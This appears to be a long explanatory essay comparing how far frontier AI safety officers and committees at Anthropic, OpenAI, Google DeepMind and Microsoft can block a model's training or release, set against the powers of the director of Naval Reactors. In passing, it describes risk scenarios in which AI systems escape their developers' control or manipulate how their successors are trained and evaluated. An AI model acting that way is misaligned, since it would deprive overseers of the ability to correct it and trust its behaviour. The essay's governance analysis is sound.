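# Who can stop a release? Decision rights of frontier AI safety bodies compared with the director of Naval Reactors

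## What does it mean for a safety body to have the power to block?

Frontier models are among the most capable AI models of their time. The few companies that build them accept that such a model could do severe harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developers' control. Several have therefore given an officer, council or committee some part in deciding whether a model is safe to build or release. These bodies have similar titles but quite different powers. A useful comparison is Naval Reactors, a US government organisation whose head has been responsible for the safety of warship reactors under the same order since 1982.

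### The bodies

Naval Reactors belongs jointly to the US Navy and the Department of Energy and is responsible for the nuclear plants that power American submarines and aircraft carriers. One director heads it in both departments under an executive order signed by President Ronald Reagan (Reagan Library, 1982). In *Powering the Navy*, the Department of Energy describes Naval Reactors' remit as "cradle-to-grave responsibility".

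Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a staff member who carries out the company's safety framework. This framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026), sets out how Anthropic assesses and limits the most severe risks of its models. The officer's duties under the policy include approving decisions to develop or deploy a model.

OpenAI has two safety bodies. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of company leaders, recommends safeguards to top management. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a board committee above management. It became an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024).

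Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, refers safety questions to councils of senior staff, including a Responsibility and Safety Council. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the safety frameworks of several companies, including Google DeepMind's, and listed among their common elements a commitment to stop deployment if dangerous capabilities emerge before the safeguards are ready. Such a commitment does not specify who decides whether that has happened.

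In the last arrangement, Microsoft, which builds OpenAI's models into its own products, runs a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) with OpenAI. The board's processes date from 2021. According to Microsoft (2023), the two companies agreed on capability thresholds that trigger a joint review before a model's first release.

### From training to release

Developers first train a frontier model on an enormous quantity of text, then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Someone could block training before it begins, but would have to rely on forecasts because there would be no model to test. Someone could also stop training partway through, because developers save intermediate versions, called checkpoints, and can test them. OpenAI commits to testing checkpoints when its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development. If a model reaches what the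 company calls a Critical capability, one that opens a qualitatively new route to severe harm, OpenAI says it will halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Testing comes next, though in practice it overlaps with training. At OpenAI, every model that the framework covers goes through automated evaluations, and some go on to "deep dives" with human experts or outside laboratories. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what a determined misuser could get out of it. The next step is to judge whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and, if it has, whether the safeguards are good enough. A finding that the model falls short of the threshold usually ends the review, even though that judgment can look like a technical formality.

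Many models then go into internal deployment, where the company's own staff start using them. The public does not see this stage, which carries its own risks. Anthropic warns that AI systems used heavily inside AI companies could have the opportunity to manipulate how their successors are trained and how people assess them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review process before internal deployment, but outsiders have no opportunity to review the model at that point. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, and staff may be using the model by then.

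Most people who talk about stopping a release mean external deployment, to customers and the public. A refusal at this stage can be partial, with the company delaying the release, admitting only trusted users or adding safeguards. Before GPT-4o launched in 2024, with little time for testing, OpenAI's leaders agreed to ship an earlier, already tested version if the evaluations turned up anything alarming, a company representative said in an article carried by the Sun Journal.

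A model may need further safety review after its launch. Microsoft runs a separate review when it puts a model into a product, and OpenAI treats a major change, such as letting customers fine-tune a model, as a new deployment that may need a new review. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is the change that deserves the most care, because a company can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

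### Advising, agreeing, blocking, overruling

A decision right is a recognised power to settle a question, not just a right to be heard on it. Safety bodies vary in how much of this power they have.

To advise is to give a recommendation that the decision-maker is free to reject, as when a surveyor tells a couple that a house has a rotten roof and they buy it anyway. Joint approval means that two or more parties must each agree before something proceeds, as when a bank pays a cheque only if both account holders have signed it. To block is to stop an action by refusing approval or ordering a halt, without needing anyone else's agreement, as a lifeguard does by clearing the pool after hearing thunder. To overrule is to set aside a body's decision and go ahead, as the pool's manager does by letting the swimmers back in over the lifeguard's objection.

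A body can have the power to block a decision even if someone else can overrule it. A lifeguard, for example, can stop people from swimming until a manager arrives and lets them back in. Saying that a body can block is therefore incomplete without saying who can undo the block and how difficult that would be for them. Under joint approval, each party can in principle block the other, but if the rules don't cover disagreements, the more senior party may end up deciding.

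Advice can influence a decision even when it isn't binding. OpenAI commits to documenting the advisory group's reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information. It is somewhat harder for a chief executive to reject a recommendation that colleagues can read, though the decision is still the chief executive's.

### How a veto can be empty

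A formal power to block can fail in practice, most obviously because someone can dismiss the person who holds it. The director of Naval Reactors serves an eight-year term, which the secretaries of Energy and the Navy can cut short only if both agree. OpenAI's leadership appoints members of its advisory group for one-year terms. Even a board seat offers limited protection. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of the directors behind the dismissal left, according to a summary of a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Tech Brew, a business newsletter.

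A veto is also useless to someone who hears of the decision too late. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said the board learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Fortune, 2024). According to the *New Yorker* investigation, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without clearance from the joint safety board. The Indian news outlet Madhyamam, which relayed this, added that Microsoft first denied the test and then confirmed it. Wrong information can do the same damage. Ronan Farrow, a journalist on the investigation, alleged that Altman told the board in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. When Toner asked for the paperwork, he wrote, she found that the most controversial features had no such approval (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*).

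Reviewers who have no staff to test a model must trust the people who built it, and may not notice how much they do. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites the criticism that a company's risk staff might see only what the business side chooses to show them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which tested whether the company's models could aid a biological or cyber attack, and merged it into other groups, according to *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026). The testing may well continue in those groups, but without a dedicated team, a reviewing committee could find it harder to get straight answers.

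Finally, someone can rewrite the rule that the veto enforces. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. In earlier versions, the company committed to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since the third version, it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that a careful developer who pauses alone may let careless ones take the lead. An officer who enforces the newer text therefore has less to enforce. The naval order is harder to change because Congress passed a statute, available on the US government's GovInfo site, that keeps it in force "until changed by law".

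These failures suggest seven questions to put to any safety body:

1. What does it cover? A committee that reviews only public releases has no say over a model that staff already use.
2. Is its consent required? If the rules let a launch proceed without the body's agreement, the body advises.
3. Does silence mean go? Where a body must approve, its delay holds up the launch. Where it may only object, its delay helps the launch along. OpenAI has settled the point for its advisory group: leadership can decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster".
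4. Who can overrule it, and does anyone else find out when they do?
5. Who appoints its members, and who can remove them?
6. Who can change its powers?
7. Has anyone used the power? This is the hardest to interpret. A body that has never refused may have had no cause to, or may have known that a refusal would not stick.

### Where a safety officer sits in a company

Other industries faced a version of this problem earlier, and many, especially banks, adopted the three lines of defence. The current version is the Three Lines Model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA, 2020), the profession's international body. The first line is the people who make and sell the product, and they are responsible for the risks that come with it. The second line, which usually includes the risk and compliance departments, supplies expertise on risk and monitors and challenges the first line. The third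 line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board. The board hires and fires the head of audit, and the two can meet without management present.

Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, applied the three lines of defense model to AI companies. In his proposal, research leads and product managers form the first line and ultimately answer to an executive such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. The second line includes a risk team under a chief risk officer.

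An AI safety officer, or a body like OpenAI's advisory group, would also most naturally sit in the second line. The IIA says second-line roles "are never fully independent from management", even when they report to the board. An officer in the third line would be more independent but would lose the veto, because internal auditors stay independent by keeping out of management's decisions. An auditor who had approved a launch could hardly judge impartially later whether the approval was sound.

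Anthropic has combined the first and second lines. In October 2024 it announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would become Responsible Scaling Officer, which gave him both a first-line job and a second-line job on Schuett's scheme. The IIA allows this, but the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends separate management for the people who develop a system and the people who test it. One advantage of combining the roles is that a chief scientist probably has the skill to challenge the first line, which critics of the three lines say second-line staff often lack. But a chief scientist also has reasons to want the model released. The director of Naval Reactors is likewise responsible for both the design of the reactors and their safety, so separation cannot be the only workable design.

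The three lines model describes who does what, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors, 75 per cent of those who knew the model reported that their organisation followed it, though in 2022 Schuett found no sign that the leading AI companies had adopted it. Schuett also cites a criticism that applies to any company with several safety bodies: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

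### Three kinds of evidence

A published policy shows what a company has said it will do. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary and can change it. The exact wording still matters because it often determines whether a safety body advises or approves.

A legally binding instrument, such as a statute, an executive order or a contract, constrains even people who would rather ignore it. The naval order is the clearest example. Some documents fall between binding instruments and voluntary policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has legal backing because the company wrote it to meet its duties under Californian and European rules, but OpenAI chose most of the wording and handles the updates.

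Observed cases show what people did when a decision came up, but they are scarce and easy to over-read, and many reach the public through journalists and unnamed insiders. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could keep up with the pace of development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause is good evidence that a leading company can hold back its models, but much weaker evidence that a safety officer could force a company to do so, because the chief executive announced it in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

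Accounts of policy and practice can also seem to conflict when both are true. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that the joint board's review had covered GPT-4, but according to the later reporting, Microsoft tested the same model in India without the board's clearance. The board may well have reviewed the model, and a team may still have started a test without waiting for that review.

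## What can the director of Naval Reactors decide, and who can overrule the director?

Executive Order 12344, which Ronald Reagan signed on 1 February 1982, mostly formalised existing practice. Its stated purpose was to preserve "the basic structure, policies, and practices" of the naval reactor programme (Reagan Library). Hyman Rickover, a Navy engineer, had largely established those practices. He went to the atomic laboratories at Oak Ridge in 1946 to learn how a reactor might drive a ship, and then ran the programme for more than three decades. *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (Duncan, 1990) is the official account of how he did so.

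The next president can normally withdraw an executive order, but a statute protects this one. Congress passed the statute in October 1984 as section 1634 of a defence act, according to GovInfo, so a president who wants to cut the director's powers must persuade Congress to change the law. The provision was in section 2511 of Title 50 of the US Code, the official collection of federal statutes, until 18 December 2025. Congress then repealed that section and restated it as section 6102 of Title 10, as Counsel Stack's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* records. The move reorganised the code and did not change the text of the order.

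### One person, two jobs

The director's two posts have separate chains of command. On the Navy side, the director reports directly to the Chief of Naval Operations, the service's most senior officer. On the civilian side, Congress in 1999 made the director a deputy administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Under Section 2406 of Title 50, in GovInfo's *War and National Defense*, the director reports to the Secretary of Energy through that agency's administrator.

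The administrator has limited control over Naval Reactors. According to GovInfo, the section that defines the administrator's authority covers all the agency's programmes except the functions of Naval Reactors. Reports pass through the administrator, but orders about reactors don't originate there. The director also has "direct access" to both secretaries, which should prevent anyone in between from withholding bad news.

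Rank also helps the director. A naval officer who becomes director is nominated for the grade of admiral, the same four-star grade as the Chief of Naval Operations. A civilian can also be director, but every director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion.

Rickover used his two posts together to get around the limits of each. As an engineering officer, he had no naval authority over captains at sea. But he was also an official of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the civilian half of the programme before the Department of Energy did, and in that post he had a duty to ensure that reactor operators were competent. When the fleet grew too large for his own staff to examine every crew, his deputy, William Wegner, used the commission's mandate to set up examining boards of nuclear-trained fleet officers. Rickover chose every member and received a copy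 of every report.

### The powers one by one

Under the order, the director decides nearly every technical matter, and the choice of people requires the director's agreement. None of the powers in the order is limited to making recommendations.

| Matter | What the director does under the order | Kind of right |
|---|---|---|
| Design, research and development | Supervises all of it for every naval reactor plant | Decides |
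| Construction and testing | Sets specifications, inspects the work, certifies the plant | Decides, and can block by withholding certification |
| Operation | Sets operating practices and procedures | Decides the rules, while the captain commands the ship |
| Maintenance, refuelling and disposal | Supervises each stage to the end of the plant's life | Decides |
| Laboratories | Directly supervises the Bettis and Knolls laboratories, the facility that handles used cores, and the prototype reactors on land | Decides |
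| Procurement | Buys plants and components, and oversees the programme's purchasing and finances | Decides, within the money available |
| Training | Supervises the programmes, including the Navy's nuclear power schools | Decides |
| Selection, qualification and assignment of operators | Assists and concurs | Joint approval |
| Reactor safety and radiation | Prescribes and enforces the standards | Decides |

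The right-hand column is an interpretation. Reagan's order assigns the director responsibilities, but it does not mention a veto or make the director's decisions final. The power to block follows from the tasks, because a plant that needs certification cannot properly be operated until someone certifies it.

According to Duncan, Rickover's staff quizzed the crew when a shipyard had nearly finished a vessel. Rickover let the crew bring the reactor to criticality, the point at which the chain reaction sustains itself, only when he was satisfied with what they knew. This meant a yard could finish a submarine on schedule and still have to wait for his approval. He required another quiz after each refuelling.

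He also used the power against someone senior to him. In 1957 the chief of the Bureau of Ships, the Navy organisation that included Rickover's office, proposed cutting the heavy shielding around reactors to save weight. Rickover had already decided that nobody in the programme would receive more radiation than civilian authorities allowed for civilians, and he kept the shielding. This is one of the clearest examples in the history of a safety refusal that held, but it predates the order by 25 years, and Rickover already had unusual standing with Congress.

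In engineering, technical authority is the power to set technical requirements and to grant or refuse exceptions to them. It is usually held by someone other than the person who manages cost and schedule, but the director of Naval Reactors also oversees the programme's budget and contracts. For the ship as a whole, the roles are separate, and other officials decide what the Navy will pay and when it wants delivery.

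These powers would be of little use to a director who learned of problems late. The order gives the director direct access to the government staff who supervise, operate or maintain the plants. Rickover placed representatives in shipyards and factories who sent him weekly letters meant only for him, and they became known as "Rickover's spies". The current director, Admiral William Houston, still gets some information in person. He told senators that he led the sea trials of two submarines in 2025 (Houston (2026), in *Statement of Admiral William Houston*).

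### Choosing and removing operators

The table puts personnel under joint approval because the order uses the word "concurrence". In practice, Rickover treated personnel selection as his own decision. He interviewed every officer who applied for nuclear training, thousands in all. The naval officer who wrote the foreword to Duncan's book thought the interviews were mostly about dominance and noted that they seldom touched on nuclear engineering. He thought the applicants Rickover rejected were as able as those he accepted. Houston still interviews hundreds of candidates himself.

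Once a ship was in service, the examining boards took over. A submarine's board had four officers, led by a captain who had commanded a submarine. They went through the records, watched the crew deal with staged emergencies such as a sudden reactor shutdown, and graded the ship in six categories. The board could not give orders to anyone on watch. The commanding officer stayed responsible for the ship and could stop a drill that was going badly. A commanding officer whose ship's performance had declined had to write to Rickover explaining why and committing to specific corrections. If several grades had fallen below average, he could also expect a very unpleasant telephone call.

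The best-documented modern use of the director's power over people is the cheating case at Charleston, South Carolina, where the Navy trains sailors on working reactors. In early February 2014, the Chief of Naval Operations, Admiral Jonathan Greenert, and the director at the time, Admiral John Richardson, held a Pentagon briefing the day after learning that senior enlisted operators had allegedly shared a written qualification exam (Department of Defense, 2014). *Navy Probes Cheating Allegations at Nuke Reactor School* reported that investigators were then looking at about 30 of the unit's 150 watch-standers, the sailors who operate the reactor in shifts (Garamone, 2014).

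The number grew to 78. CBS News' *Navy kicks out 34 for cheating on nuclear training tests* gives the outcome:

- 34 sailors lost their places in the nuclear programme, and the Navy began discharging them.
- Two had their punishments suspended because they had played a minimal part.
- Richardson exonerated 32.
- Ten, believed to be at the centre of the ring, remained under criminal investigation by a separate Navy agency.

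Richardson also gave one officer a verbal warning for poor oversight of the exams. Courthouse News reported from the investigation documents that the 34 also lost their security clearances.

The director had real power over who could work on a reactor, and used it on a large scale. But the cheating had gone on since at least 2007, despite the inspections the programme is known for. It came out because one sailor spoke up. He had hesitated until he saw news reports of Air Force officers cheating on nuclear weapons exams, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 33*. Seven other sailors said that fear of repercussions had kept them quiet. Richardson was vouching for a programme he ran himself when he told reporters that there was "never any question" about the safety of the reactors.

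### No outside licence

Civilian nuclear power stations in the United States need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent agency. The Atomic Energy Act exempts reactors that the military acquires and uses for defence, so the Navy does not need a licence for the reactors on its ships. The director regulates them instead, and under the order prescribes and enforces safety standards for workers, operators and the general public.

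This gives Naval Reactors a good deal of latitude. Its engineers recently refuelled two Los Angeles-class submarines with reactor cores that had been in storage for several decades. They had not refuelled a submarine of that class for nearly 15 years. Houston presented this to senators as a success built on accumulated expertise, and it may well be one, but it was his own organisation that judged the old cores fit for use.

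Outside review has been mostly advisory. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission set up a group of technical experts to advise on reactor safety, which later became the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards and was written into law. Rickover's engineers prepared meticulously before presenting their designs to it, because an adverse report would have done them great damage. The committee found that the naval plants could operate without undue risk, provided that Naval Reactors remained responsible for training the operators, which made the director's control of training part of the safety case.

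Congress can also bring in outside investigators. In February 1978 the *Boston Globe* published the findings of Thomas Najarian, a doctor who suspected that nuclear workers at the Portsmouth Naval Shipyard were dying of leukaemia unusually often. He counted ten definite deaths and estimated another twelve, where he would have expected five. Rickover testified that the workers' exposure was far below the national standard, and Najarian and the newspaper would not release their data. A House subcommittee nevertheless asked the federal health department to investigate, and the department assigned the work to its disease and workplace-safety specialists.

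A foreign government once exercised a more direct check. In May 1968 a Japanese monitoring boat picked up abnormal radiation readings near the submarine *Swordfish* in the port of Sasebo, a thousand times lower than the levels that international authorities considered acceptable. Three of Rickover's staff flew to Tokyo, worked through the data with the Japanese, and concluded that the submarine had released nothing. No one ever found a satisfactory explanation for the readings. Despite the staff's conclusion, the Japanese government, under political pressure at home, suspended visits by American nuclear ships until October.

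### Who can overrule the director?

On paper, the director's superiors can overrule the director. They are the Chief of Naval Operations, the two secretaries and, above them, the president. The order doesn't forbid any of them to reject a technical decision.

The director's dual post makes it harder for a Navy secretary to overrule the director. If a Navy secretary wanted a submarine to sail with a reactor that the director considered unsafe, the director could object directly to the Energy Secretary. The director's responsibility for reactor safety also comes from the Department of Energy, and a Navy secretary cannot cancel that half of the job. Congress has also limited the Energy Secretary's power over the office by barring the secretary, with listed exceptions, from abolishing or moving parts of the nuclear agency to which the director belongs. The order has no rule for cases where the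 two secretaries disagree about a technical question, so presumably the president would decide.

Superiors have clearly overruled a director on other matters, above all on which ships the Navy should build. The classic example is the aircraft carrier that became the *John F. Kennedy*. In September 1961 Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, set out budget assumptions that allowed the Navy new carriers in the 1963, 1965 and 1967 budgets, none of them nuclear. The first nuclear carrier, the *Enterprise*, had not yet gone to sea.

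Rickover went to his allies in Congress. On 31 March 1962, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the *Enterprise* off Cuba and held a hearing on board that evening. Rickover told them that unless they applied pressure, the country would not have a nuclear surface navy. The chairman praised the ship to the press afterwards but said nothing about building more, because other committees controlled shipbuilding money.

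By the end of that year the Bettis laboratory had improved a four-reactor plant enough that it might fit the planned carrier, then known as CVA-67. Rickover asked the Bureau of Ships to check, and the bureau found that the plant would fit after extensive redesign. It would add about $113 million to the cost, including $32 million for the first load of fuel, which would last about seven years. The bureau's chief did not endorse the change for this ship but suggested considering the plant for later ones. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, Glenn Seaborg, wrote to McNamara in January 1963 in support of nuclear power, but McNamara refused. The ship was the last American carrier without a reactor, according to *Integrity at the Helm*, a publication on the carrier *Gerald R. Ford*.

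Spitz (1972), in *Conventional Versus Nuclear Power for CVA-67*, presented the affair as a study of defence management, and that is the right heading for it. Rickover lost an argument about money and military value. He had no decision right there to begin with, so nobody set one aside. McNamara was declining to buy a reactor, which is quite different from ordering Rickover to start one that he thought dangerous, and the case therefore offers little guidance on what would happen if a secretary did the second thing. (The Navy did eventually get a nuclear *John F. Kennedy*. Houston took part in the trials of a new carrier of that name in early 2026.)

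In a 2026 dispute over battleships, political leaders wanted more reactors rather than fewer. In January the Chief of Naval Operations, Admiral Daryl Caudle, suggested that nuclear power would delay President Trump's planned class of battleships too much. In April the Navy secretary, John Phelan, called nuclear power unlikely. Trump fired him two days later, reportedly in part over the battleships. In May the Navy announced that the ships would be nuclear, using the reactor from its newest carriers, and Caudle told Congress that giving up nuclear surface warships had been one of the Navy's largest mistakes. Trevithick (2026), *Nuclear-Powered Trump Class Battleships Will Reverse One Of The Navy's "Largest Mistakes"*, does not mention the director in its account of the dispute. Houston's statement to senators in April, three weeks before the announcement, did not mention a battleship either.

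The director may have given advice in private. The decision would give his organisation a great deal of new work, but the doubts that became public came from politicians. Exchange Monitor (2026) reported that Rob Wittman, a Republican congressman, questioned whether industry could make reactors for battleships as well as for carriers and submarines. *Did The Blue Wave Just Sink Trump's Battleship?* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reported resistance in both parties by November. The Navy does not expect to order the first ship before fiscal year 2028, so Congress has time to overturn the decision.

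The director does not decide where ships go. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the *Enterprise* sailed with a task force under Admiral John Hayward, who moved it south when signs of Russian submarines increased. The reactor's designers had no part in that decision, but years before, they had decided how the crew would operate the plant wherever Hayward sent it.

### Appointment and removal

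The Navy secretary, acting through the Secretary of Defense, and the Energy Secretary must each appoint the director in their own department, with the president's approval. The Senate can also delay an appointment. In 2023 Houston's nomination was delayed for about six months while one senator, Tommy Tuberville, blocked all military promotions in a dispute over an unrelated Pentagon policy, according to Defense Daily's *Houston Confirmed By Senate To Lead Naval Reactors*.

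The two secretaries can shorten or extend the director's eight-year term only if they both agree, and the order does not require them to have a reason. One secretary therefore cannot remove the director alone, but the director has no formal protection if both agree to end the term.

Rickover had none of this on paper, but he had the backing of Congress. In 1953 the Navy passed him over for promotion, which would have forced him to retire as a captain. The Senate held up the whole list of new admirals until the Navy secretary ordered a special board to reconsider, and the board promoted him. In 1961 a member of the Atomic Energy Commission wondered whether it was time for a new leader, but Seaborg, the chairman, wasn't interested. The Navy had lost every battle with him and decided to wait for him to leave.

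By 1982 Rickover was far past the normal retirement age and needed periodic extensions to stay on active duty. John Lehman, the Navy secretary, opposed another one, and Rickover left that year at 82. The foreword to Duncan's book describes him as increasingly irascible and unpredictable, taking no account of his failing powers and getting rid of each potential successor as soon as one emerged. Nobody removed him for refusing to approve a reactor, so his case is a better argument for a fixed term than a warning about political interference. Reagan's order, which took effect within a day of his retirement, set a term of eight years. That protects a director from a single hostile secretary and gives the Navy a date on which it can change directors without a fight.

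Directors' actual terms have varied. Richardson, who handled the Charleston case, served less than three years before handing over to Admiral James Caldwell in August 2015 and leaving to become Chief of Naval Operations (Dougan 2015, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program Change of Command*). His promotion shows that a term can end early without the director being dismissed. A director who hopes for promotion may also feel less independent of superiors than an eight-year term implies. Caldwell stayed almost five months beyond his eight years, until Houston took over on 10 January 2024 (Defense Daily, *Houston Takes Over Top Post at Naval Nuclear Propulsion*).

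The order does not say whether a president could dismiss the director personally. This may not matter much, because the president can dismiss both secretaries, and Phelan's dismissal showed how quickly that can happen. In September 2026, Trump announced that he would nominate Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, to replace Phelan (Ceder (2026), in *Trump to nominate Hung Cao as Navy secretary*). If the Senate confirms him, Cao will hold one of the two votes needed to end Houston's term before 2032.

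## Can Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer stop a model?

On paper, the Responsible Scaling Officer can probably stop a model. Anthropic's policy makes the officer's approval part of the decision to develop or release a model, alongside that of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. But the officer has no fixed term and no statute to rely on, and Anthropic has no written rule for what happens if the two disagree.

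Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has been in force since 8 July. Anthropic calls it voluntary, although California now requires large developers to publish a framework.

### Who decides, and who hears about it later

The main document in the process is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers the company's public models and its riskier internal models, and sets out whether Anthropic thinks their benefits justify their risks. Company experts draft the report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then receive the report and comments, and together make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it.

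The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) receive the decision promptly after it is made, along with the report and the internal comments, but in most cases neither has to approve anything. The trust is a group of trustees who have no financial interest in Anthropic, and it elects a majority of the directors.

The exception is a decision that relies on what Anthropic calls a marginal risk analysis. This is the argument that AI systems like Anthropic's are creating a high level of risk across the industry, but that its own model adds little because competitors' models are already available. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. This joint approval is the strongest check in the policy. But Anthropic gives judgement calls about the policy to the officer, and whether the argument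 played a major role is one of them.

Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model. If staff start using a risky model between two reports, the next report has to explain how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. When Anthropic publicly releases a significantly more capable model, it publishes a separate analysis. An officer who wanted to stop a launch between reports would therefore have to rely mainly on the job description.

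### Six duties

Anthropic lists six duties for the officer, and adds that there may be others:

1. Propose updates to the policy as needed.
2. Approve relevant decisions about developing or deploying models, using the company's risk assessments.
3. Review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.
4. Oversee how the company carries out the policy, including whether it provides enough resources.
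5. Receive and address reports that someone may have broken the policy.
6. Make judgement calls on interpreting and applying the policy.

The second duty is the closest to a veto. Someone whose job is to approve a decision can normally refuse, and the Risk Report procedure supports this reading because the officer and the chief executive decide jointly under it.

However, Anthropic doesn't define which decisions are "relevant". It also doesn't provide for a tie-break, a referral to the board or a default outcome if Amodei wants to release a model and the officer doesn't. The lack of a deadlock rule arguably favours the officer, because if the two must decide together and can't agree, the model stays unreleased. But the officer is "a designated member of staff", and Anthropic sets no rules on who appoints the officer, for how long, or who can dismiss them. A determined chief executive might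 therefore replace the officer. The first argument fits the wording better, but the second is probably a better guide to what would happen in a serious dispute.

The sixth duty, interpreting the policy, gives the officer some extra leverage, since the officer can rule that a launch needs approval. It also makes it easier for an accommodating officer to rule that approval isn't needed.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged investors to ask how Anthropic would resolve a disagreement among management, the board and the trust. Sharma, a US delegate to an international committee on AI standards, thinks that anyone who overrides a pause should have to put their name and reasons on record before the release. Anthropic's policy does not require this.

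### Who has held the post

Jared Kaplan took over the post in October 2024 from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder and the chief technology officer. Each held it alongside a senior job building the models.

Anthropic's policy doesn't specify whom the officer reports to. As chief science officer, Kaplan would presumably report to Amodei, so the chief executive would need the agreement of his own subordinate. The post does carry some seniority. In its rules on complaints, Anthropic promises staff a contact who is an executive and "does not report to the RSO", which suggests that some executives do.

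Both holders of the post are also co-founders with a large personal stake in the company. Each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026). Anthropic (2026) set a price of $83 a share for its initial public offering, which closed on 20 November, so each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion at that price. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, so a fall in the share price would mostly cost the causes they support. Even so, a co-founder who delays a launch also delays their own company's revenue.

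A founder has some advantages in this job. Amodei would find it much harder to sideline a billionaire co-founder than a compliance manager, and such an officer could resign without financial worry.

### From a promise to pause to a judgement

What the officer can insist on depends on what the policy requires, and Anthropic has rewritten this part substantially.

| Version | Who decides | If safeguards aren't ready |
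|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Creates the officer's post; the board approves the tests in advance | Anthropic pauses |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | The chief executive and the officer | Anthropic neither trains nor deploys the model |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | The chief executive and the officer, plus the board and the trust where marginal risk plays a major role | Anthropic promises a delay only in certain situations involving competitors |

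The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with protections that Anthropic had to put in place before its models reached the next level of capability. If it couldn't do so in time, it committed to pausing development and deployment, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The second generation, which began in October 2024, kept that commitment but no longer had the board approve tests in advance. Anthropic said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to keep up. Version 2.2 changed only a point about security against insiders.

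*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced Anthropic's unconditional promise with an appendix on competitors, which commits the company to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, one that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. Anthropic will then wait until its own measures match theirs.

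Neither situation is the one most people worry about, a close race in which some competitors are careless. In such a race, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a delay.

Anthropic's main defence is that a lone pause could hand the lead to careless competitors. It adds that the company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation hasn't yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It also found fixed lists of required controls too rigid for capabilities that nobody has yet seen. After readers asked about the wording, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate.

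The defence is partly convincing. A promise that the company would break under pressure is of little use, and under the new version Anthropic has to admit publicly when it thinks a model's absolute risk is significant. But the argument about competitors doesn't address how the change weakens the officer inside the company. In the essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a longtime critic of Anthropic recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses sailing past the sirens. The officer could once point to a rule that colleagues believed was binding, but now has to persuade the chief executive that a particular delay is worth the money.

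In its October 2024 review, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline and had left some basic techniques out of others. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter deadline forced teams to rush. The extension may well have been sensible, and Anthropic disclosed the lapses voluntarily, but the company itself decided both how serious they were and how to respond.

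Under the current rules, the chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy and the board approves them. The trust is only consulted. Taken literally, these rules would let the officer hold up a weaker policy by refusing to propose it, though this depends on the same untested assumption as the veto over models.

### Complaints about the officer

Staff can report suspected violations of the policy, anonymously if they like, to the officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

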